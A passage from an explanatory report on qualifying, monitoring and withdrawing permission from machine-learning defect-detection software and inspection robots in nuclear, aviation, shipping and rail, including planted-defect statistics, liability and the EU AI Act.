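European nuclear operators have more specific advice from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which publishes methods for qualifying inspection equipment, procedures and people. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) describes four ways to use machine learning software. The last column of the table below is an interpretation, since ENIQ doesn't use the NRC's levels.

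| Use of the software | What the analyst examines | What needs qualification | Nearest NRC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check after the analyst's own review | Everything | The software, because its results may influence the analyst | 2 |
| Alerts during the analyst's review | Everything | The software, for the same reason | 2 |
| Screening | Only what the software flags | Mainly whether it finds and locates flaws | Between 2 and 3 |
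| Autonomous analysis | Nothing | Detection, location, type and size | 3 or 4 |

ENIQ considers exempting software from qualification when it is used as a second check, because the analyst has already reviewed everything, but concludes that the software needs qualification however it is used. This is stricter than EASA's proposal for aviation, which could exempt a tool used as a second check. ENIQ's caution is reasonable given the experiments on automation bias.

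Engineers qualifying an inspection method often test a few worst-case flaws and use physics to argue that it will find easier ones too. This argument is weaker for machine learning, where a flaw may be hard to detect simply because the training data contained few like it. ENIQ therefore expects more experimental evidence and suggests treating underrepresented flaws as worst cases. It also recommends a blind trial, in which the developers know nothing about the test data beforehand. A possible pass mark is finding every flaw at or above the target size.

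The software must be frozen before the trial and stay frozen afterwards. A second copy could keep learning from new inspections, but nobody could use its results until it had qualified as the next version. ENIQ also suggests watching the false-call rate, because unfamiliar data may produce extra false calls before anyone notices a miss. The false-call rate would give no such warning if a weak signal made the software flag less of everything.

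ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) now lists this recommended practice alongside its others. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that the qualification bodies its researchers met considered the ENIQ framework flexible enough for machine learning.

### Trials on reactor heads

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has tested software that screens inspection data from the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. A probe scans each tube with ultrasound, and several analysts normally review all the data during a shutdown, although almost all of it shows metal without flaws. In the trials, the software flagged suspicious regions and analysts examined only those.

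Real data with flaws were scarce, so the developers used data from retired vessels, new vessels and test pieces, and added simulated flaws. All the real flaws available for training ran along the tube, so the software learned to find cracks that ran around it from simulated flaws alone.

| Data | Share flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US plant where analysts had repeatedly missed or misjudged flaws | 13% | Flagged every flawed region each time |
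| New vessel head, 65 tubes | Under 1% of the sound data | No flaws to find |
| Working plant, 78 tubes | About 2% | Same result as the inspection company's full review |
| Test pieces like those in a qualification exam | 13% to 59% | Flagged every flawed region |

The first row is encouraging because it covers flaws that people had overlooked in service, as they did at Palisades. The working plant is a better test of time saved. The software reduced about 7 km of scan data there to 141 m, which took about four minutes per tube, or just over five hours for all 78. But agreement with the inspection company can't reveal a flaw that both missed. The test pieces contained far more flaws than a working plant and were a fairly easy test, because software that flags up to 59% of the data is less likely to leave out a flaw than software that flags 2%.

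EPRI's team also retrained the software at the plant. It had flagged about 5% of the data from the previous shutdown, partly because of a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The team used three files to train it on this feature, checked that it still found the flaws in a benchmark set, and cut the flags to 2%. Retraining was useful in a trial, but in a qualified inspection the software would have to be qualified again, because it would no longer be the version that had passed.

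The analysts still had to decide what each flag meant. About 56% of the flags came from weld interference or mechanical marks, which need an experienced person to interpret, and only about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube. In EPRI's proposed qualification exam, the examiners would first check whether the software had flagged every flawed region. If it had missed one, the attempt would fail before the analyst began, because the analyst would have had no chance to find that flaw.

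### What the national laboratories found

An independent test gave less favorable results. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025), an NRC-funded study from two US national laboratories, tested a commercial system called Box on welds that join different metals. Most of the flaws were fatigue cracks made with heat, and a few were machined notches.

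Box found 92.5% of the flaws (95% range 81% to 99%) and missed three, which implies a set of about 40. Only 44% of its reports were correct, which implies that about 47 of 84 were false. A senior ultrasonic inspector compared every report with the known flaws and counted only one report per flaw. An analyst in a real plant would also have to sort out the duplicates.

A newer version from June 2025 found all 40 flaws but made more false calls. That result gives 95% confidence that the detection rate for similar flaws is at least about 93%, provided the developers hadn't used results from these test pieces to improve the software. The newer version is probably the better choice for a reactor weld, because a missed crack is serious and a false call takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time.

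Elen and colleagues also found that a model can fail on a structure different from the one it was trained on. A model trained on a steel plate with saw cuts was tested on a pipe section with three fatigue cracks. It labelled all 480 samples from the pipe as sound, including 128 that contained part of a crack, and so scored 73% for accuracy without detecting any cracks. Two other models trained on the same plate found 97% and 99% of the flawed samples from a different pipe section, which contained both cracks and saw cuts, but one of them also flagged 56% of the sound samples.

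The laboratories' researchers concluded that machine learning could support analysts if people apply it appropriately, and listed the high false-call rate as a limitation. They studied it because of a possible shortage of certified analysts, while EPRI's reasons were large amounts of data and human fatigue. Radiation exposure was not a reason for either group, because the analysts already work from recorded data.

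### Inside an aircraft's fuel tank

An airliner's wing is mostly fuel tank, divided by ribs into bays that can be too small for a person to turn round in. Before anyone enters, staff drain and ventilate the tank, then measure the vapour and oxygen. Somebody stays outside to call for help if needed.

A tank needs much of the same preparation for an ordinary robot as for a person, because the robot's motor or battery could ignite the vapour. Once the tank is safe for the robot, it may already be nearly safe for a person, which makes the robot less useful than one might expect given the danger. A robot with certified explosion protection could go in earlier, but the protection makes it heavier and larger, and so harder to use in a cramped tank.

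A camera may not be enough either. In January 2012 EASA ordered visual inspections of cracked brackets inside the wings of some Airbus A380s, and in February it ordered eddy current inspections instead. A robot with only a camera might have helped with the visual inspections but not the eddy current ones.

A plant can sometimes leave a stuck robot in a radioactive room for years, but an aircraft can't fly with one in its fuel tank, where loose parts could reach a pump. Mechanics might have to open panels or cut through sealant to remove it. A slow robot on a cable or a flexible arm is probably a better choice than a robot that moves freely, because somebody can pull either one back out.

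### Surveying a ship's tanks

Ships' tanks are much larger, and inspectors may need scaffolding or rafts to reach the upper steel. Using a drone or crawler instead can save days and spare inspectors the risk of falls and bad air. Oil tanker crews also fill cargo tanks with inert gas to keep oxygen below 8%, which prevents explosions but would suffocate a person. In principle, a suitably protected robot could work in that gas, though the crew would have to keep air from leaking in.

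The US Navy sets limits for its own ships, but most commercial shipowners rely on a classification society. This is a private organisation that writes rules for ships and checks that they comply. The society's surveyor decides whether the structure is acceptable. For close-up surveys, the surveyor traditionally had to get within arm's reach of the steel.

Classification societies now allow a robot to inspect a ship's tank while the surveyor watches from the deck. Their shared rules require an approved company to operate the robot, and the surveyor must be satisfied with the images and normally checks selected places up close. The societies separately allow remote surveys, in which the surveyor isn't on the ship and attends by video or examines recordings. Shared requirements for remote surveys took effect in 2023 and require the same level of assurance as a survey on board. Societies have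 mostly used remote surveys for narrower jobs, such as confirming a minor repair.

With live video, the surveyor can ask the operator to go back, clean a patch of steel or look at it from another side. A programmed flight doesn't allow this, so more autonomy of movement could make the survey worse if the robot leaves before the surveyor has seen enough. However, steel walls make live video unreliable, so the robot should also record everything to onboard storage.

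Neither change lets software make the surveyor's decision. The *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* from Lloyd's Register, one of the largest classification societies, leaves responsibility for inspection results with qualified people and their organisations. The note is advisory and doesn't replace the mandatory rules.

### Whether more danger justifies more autonomy

How much autonomy of movement a robot needs depends more on whether commands can reach it in time than on how dangerous its surroundings are. The inside of a fusion reactor is much more dangerous than a drained ballast tank, yet JET's operators controlled MASCOT's arms themselves. The steel walls of a tank can block a radio signal even when the tank is harmless.

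The joint nuclear principles accept danger as a reason to use AI in some cases. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Using AI for this work lowers people's radiation dose, and the principles accept that this may far outweigh a negligible risk of damaging the cabinet. The argument depends on that risk being negligible. It would not support letting software clear a reactor weld, where removing the analyst saves no radiation dose and a missed crack could be serious.

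Danger can even be a reason for more caution about automatic clearance, because taking another look at a doubtful mark in a radioactive room means sending a person or robot back in, whereas an inspector in a hangar can walk over and touch it. The robot should therefore take extra photographs of anything doubtful before it leaves. If the link is down, software may have to choose what to photograph again. This is safe as long as the robot keeps all the other photographs and has enough battery to get out.

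## Checking the system in service and withdrawing permission

A nuclear operator can freeze its inspection software once the software has qualified, but the plant, the dirt and the lamps can still change. The software can then start to miss damage it would have found during its trial. Anyone who lets software judge damage therefore needs a way to notice when its results get worse and a plan for handing the work back to people.

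### Why a good result goes out of date

In the Boeing trial, the software falsely marked lines where the paint changed colour. An airline that adopts a two-colour livery could cause the same problem in a fleet that had passed every test. Dirt can hide a crack, and a new hangar lamp can put a reflection across it. A replacement camera may sharpen its pictures automatically, which helps a person but changes how a fine crack looks to the software. Composite parts can suffer damage that metal parts don't, and software trained on metal may miss it.

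The risk grows when software accepts photographs from many sources. O'Shei (2026), in *Inspection robotics pivots from airframes to analytics*, describes Axion, a program from the inspection company Percepto that takes in images from other companies' drones and from old archives. He argues that it is easy to stay confident in the results when a known camera moves at a known speed, but harder to verify detection quality when cameras and flight paths vary. Buyers should therefore test such a program on photographs from each of their own cameras.

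A simple program can catch some of these changes by checking each photograph for blur, brightness and distance, and sending anything outside the approved range to a person. The owner can test this check by smearing a lens or dimming a lamp. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar test on a robot designed to grasp space debris, in which monitoring software detected deliberately introduced faults. They also found requirements that the robot seemed to meet in simulation but that ran into the limits of real hardware. However, a check on image quality won't detect an unfamiliar kind of damage in a sharp photograph.

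### Records that let someone trace a miss

Suppose a repair shop finds a 12 mm crack in a panel that software cleared two years earlier. The owner needs to check whether the drone photographed that spot and, if so, whether the crack is visible in the photograph. If it is visible, either the software gave it a low score or a person dismissed the software's mark. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be a new flight path, a better camera, a lower threshold or a change in how people review the marks.

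To find out, the owner needs these records for every decision:

- the original photograph, its position on the structure, the part's serial number and any places the robot failed to cover
- the camera, its settings, the distance and the lighting
- the software version, its score and the threshold at the time, for cleared photographs as well as flagged ones
- the reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the software's output, the time taken and the reason for any override
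- the name of the person who signed, and any damage that somebody later found in the same place

Some manufacturers already collect part of this. GE Aerospace's robots scan turbine disks and record serial numbers and every dent or crack, while an inspector decides what to do with each disk, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *GE Aerospace Teaches Robots the Ins and Outs of Repairing Jet Engines*. For borescopes, AviationPros' *GE Aerospace and Waygate Technologies Debut New Automated Solution for Engine Inspections* (2026) describes templates that guide the technician to the recommended views and label the images automatically. If a later inspection finds a crack, consistent views make it easier to look for it in older images.

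Inspection records take up little storage. At 5 megabytes each, 600 photographs take up 3 gigabytes, so 1,000 aircraft inspections need about 3 terabytes. Owners therefore have little reason to delete the cleared photographs, which they will need if a defect turns out to have been missed. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs for at least six months, but a crack can take years to grow. An owner should keep the records of each inspection at least until any crack missed at that inspection would have been found or caused a failure.

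### What each check can find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People re-inspect a sample of cleared items without knowing the software's verdict | Errors the software makes repeatedly | Damage that the photograph doesn't show or that people also overlook |
| Staff plant defects and count how many the system finds | A fall in the detection rate, fairly quickly | Kinds of damage nobody planted |
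| Repair staff compare the damage they find with earlier inspections | Misses of real damage, including damage hidden from the camera | Anything in parts that nobody opens |
| The owner tracks how often people overrule the software | False calls and marks that people distrust | Everything the software left unmarked |

Re-inspection from photographs should include some hands-on checks, as in the test before approval. Pasting defects into finished photographs tests the software but not the camera or the lighting.

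Damage found at repair is the most realistic evidence, but it can come years after the inspection, and the owner needs crack growth data to tell a missed crack from one that developed later.

Override rates are easy to collect, but they can be misread. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes how operators at Sandia National Laboratories inspect ceramic parts for nuclear weapons. They see the original image beside a copy with the software's markings, then confirm, override or label each finding. If the override rate in such a system fell from 10% to 2%, the software might have improved, or the operators might have stopped checking. Deliberately adding a few false marks would help to show which, since accepting them would suggest that the operators had stopped checking.

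### Fifty planted defects

Suppose software had a POD of 0.9 when the owner approved it. Each month, staff plant 50 defects, of which the software should miss about five. The owner sets an alarm at 10 or more misses. If q is the chance of missing each defect and the misses are independent, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ C(50, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(50 − k), for k from 10 to 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k defects out of 50. With q = 0.1 this gives about 2.5%, so false alarms are rare. But if the POD has fallen to 0.8, so that the software misses twice as many defects, the alarm goes off only about 56% of the time.

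The owner can lower the alarm level or plant more defects:

| Defects planted | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm if POD is still 0.9 | Chance of an alarm if POD is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 misses | 2.5% | 56% |
| 50 | 8 misses | 12% | 81% |
| 100 | 17 misses | 2.1% | 81% |
| 200 | 29 misses | 2.7% | 98% |

Lowering the alarm level to eight misses would cause more than one false alarm a year. A test with 200 planted defects is much more reliable, but if staff can prepare only 50 defects a month, the owner has to wait four months between tests. Suppose the POD falls from 0.9 to 0.8 just after a test. The monthly test, with its alarm at 10 misses, will detect the fall after 1.8 months on average, and the four-monthly test after about 4.1 months. If the fleet has 100 real defects a month, the software will miss ten more each month than before. That adds up to about 18 extra misses before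 the monthly test detects the fall, and about 41 before the four-monthly test does.

In this example the small, frequent test is the better choice, although it has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 8% for the large one. The owner can also add up the last four months' results to catch a decline too small to show up in a single month. The planted defects must be new each time, because frozen software will normally give the same answer to the same photograph.

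A problem that affects only part of the fleet can also go unnoticed in the total. Suppose ten of the 50 defects are on a new paint colour, where the POD has dropped to 0.5, and the other 40 are on old paint, where it is still 0.9. The overall alarm would go off only about 40% of the time. A separate alarm set at four misses among those ten would go off 83% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of only about 1%. Each extra alarm adds some false alarms, so the owner should limit them to recent changes and the kinds of damage that matter most.

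### Widening permission in stages

| Stage | What the software does | Condition for going further | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Judges every photograph, but its output doesn't affect the inspection | It finds each important type of damage about as well as people do | Not applicable |
| Assistance | Shows its markings after the reviewer has recorded a judgement | People and software together find more than people alone, and enough clean photographs support the clearance limit | Reviewers accept planted false marks or drop correct findings |
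| Automatic clearance of a narrow class | Clears, for example, secondary panels on one aircraft type, photographed with one camera | Several tests pass and repair shops find no unexplained misses | An alarm, a serious miss or an untested change |
| Wider scope | Clears further classes, added one at a time | Each new class has its own evidence | The same reasons, applied to the class affected |

Before the first clearance, the owner should write down the reasons for returning to human review and give that decision to somebody whose targets don't depend on how quickly aircraft leave the hangar. After an alarm, people should take over the review while staff run a second test. Passing it isn't enough to restore permission, because software with a POD of 0.8 would pass 44% of the time.

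Withdrawing permission doesn't correct mistakes the software has already made. If the software last passed a test a month ago and has cleared 60,000 photographs since, reviewing them all at 25 seconds each takes about 417 hours. Reviewers can start with the parts where a missed defect would do the most harm and with photographs that only just passed.

Railroads in the United States are trying a similar arrangement with machines that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails. Federal rules generally require people to inspect busy track twice a week. The Association of American Railroads asked to reduce this to twice a month and add a monthly measurement by machine. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) instead allowed one visual inspection a week on track that a machine measures at least monthly. A trained person must validate the data, and staff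 must verify every reported defect on the track.

Railroads must return to two visual inspections from the next inspection week if the machine finds, per 100 miles, more than two defects or more than 0.1 defects of an especially serious kind. They must also report derailments within 24 hours and list any stretches that an inspection missed. A limit that automatically restores human inspection is a good idea, but this one measures the condition of the track, not the reliability of the machine. If a faulty sensor started finding only half of the defects, the railroad's figures would improve. The weekly visual inspection and the required record of whether the equipment was working reduce this danger, but none of the conditions sets a minimum detection rate.

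The limit applies to the average across a group of track, and the railroads propose the groups, so the average can hide a bad stretch. In an invented example, 100 miles with ten defects would be far over the limit alone, but would pass as part of a 1,000-mile group with 15 defects. An aircraft owner who averages results across a fleet would have the same problem.

The main rail maintenance union objects that track geometry accounts for only a fraction of possible defects, and members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote that the agency should not let railroads rely too heavily on technology. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which supports automation, reports in *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* that machines identified more than ten times as many defects as people did in some pilots. Both the union's objection and the Alliance's figure can be true, since machines can be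 much better at measuring geometry and still miss other kinds of damage. Four large railroads began using the arrangement between spring and August 2026. It expires in December 2030, and the agency can suspend or end it earlier.

### Whether people can still take over

A railroad that has to go back to two visual inspections a week must double its inspections almost immediately. Under the railroads' original request, it would have had to more than quadruple them. The agency's smaller reduction therefore also made it more realistic to fall back on human inspectors.

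An airline that lets software screen its photographs could find it hard to go back to having people review them all. If it inspects ten aircraft a day and a person sees only 30 photographs of each, the review takes about two hours a day. Without the software, it takes about 42 hours, more than five people's work. If the airline has kept only one reviewer, withdrawing permission would ground aircraft, and managers would be under pressure to dismiss the alarm.

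Buntz reports that training one operator for Sandia's manual inspections can take one to two years, so hiring people in a hurry is not a solution. Sam Blazek of GE Aerospace told Tomorrow's World Today that automating the easier, more repeatable work lets inspectors concentrate on the issues that need their attention. But beginners learn what sound metal looks like from easy cases. Experienced inspectors may also lose practice, particularly at searching photographs that the software hasn't marked.

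One remedy is to have people review some aircraft in full without the software. In this example, reviewing one aircraft a day takes a little over four hours, and the results also serve as the blind re-inspection. The airline would still need a way to get more reviewers after an alarm, such as an agreement with another maintenance company. It could switch the software off for one day a year to test this plan. If it can't keep enough people in practice, it should treat the software as irreplaceable and require stronger evidence before relying on it.

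### Who answers for a missed defect

Sharma and Pursiainen write that giving operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. A system can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so in practice responsibility falls on people and companies.

When an inspection misses damage, the operator is usually held responsible first, because it chose the software and has to keep the asset safe. On international flights, for example, injured passengers can generally claim from the airline without proving who missed a crack. The airline may then try to recover the money from others. The person who signed the release is responsible for a false statement or a check they skipped. The aircraft's manufacturer may share responsibility if the airline followed a method in the manufacturer's manual that could never have shown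 the damage. The software supplier may be responsible if it exaggerated what the software could find or if an update broke the detector, but its contract may limit how much it has to pay.

A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured passenger could use it to claim from a software supplier. An airline couldn't use it to recover the value of its aircraft, because the directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. The airline has to rely on its contract for that, and the contract should require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses, announce changes and provide the records that an investigation would need.

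### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component, which now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The definition excludes software used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that checks the gloss of an airliner's paint is therefore probably not a safety component, while one that clears photographs of critical steel members is much more likely to qualify.

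Being a safety component isn't enough to make software high-risk. It must also fall under one of two routes:

| Route | Possible inspection example | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | An alarm that monitors water pressure in a dam used for water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under listed EU safety laws that require an independent assessment | Software built into pressure equipment to detect dangerous damage | 2 August 2028 |

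Bridge inspection software is harder to classify. A supplier could argue that a program used at a desk to sort photographs is not a component in the management and operation of road traffic. That argument is weaker if the bridge stays open because the program found nothing and no person checked. The Act also exempts some infrastructure systems that pose no significant risk, such as software that only improves the result of work a person has already completed. Software that checks photographs after an inspector has recorded a judgement might qualify for this exemption, but the supplier must document its reasons for claiming it and give them to the authorities on request.

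White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists machinery and aviation equipment under the 2028 date, but the Act mostly affects both indirectly. The amendment moves the requirements for machinery into the EU's machinery rules, which must include them by August 2028. *Article 108*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, so an airline will probably meet them through EASA's rules.

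Where the Act applies directly, Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 14, which the 2026 amendment didn't change, doesn't require anyone to look at every photograph, so planted defects and blind re-inspection would be a good way to make oversight of automatic clearance effective in the article's sense.

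Software already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage suppliers from improving old software. It also depends on changes to the design, not the surroundings, so an unchanged program could stay exempt even if new paint or a new camera made it much less reliable.

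### A signature without control

Under the screening arrangement, a mechanic may sign for an aircraft after seeing 30 of its 600 photographs. If one of the other 570 shows a crack, the mechanic could lose their licence for missing it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Arkansas inspector who lost his job over the Memphis crack was in a different position, since he could have seen it himself.

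Defenders of the signature can reply that mechanics have always relied on other people's work. A mechanic who measures a dent with a gauge checks that its calibration is in date but doesn't test the gauge. The signature then means that the mechanic followed an approved procedure with approved equipment, and someone else is responsible for the calibration.

That reply is convincing only if software has an equivalent of the calibration certificate. A named manager could sign a monthly statement that the software had passed its test with planted defects and that nothing important had changed. The mechanic would sign for the photographs they examined. They would need the time and authority to open any cleared photograph and to keep the aircraft on the ground without being punished for the delay. The wording US rules require in an airline's release would probably have to change first.
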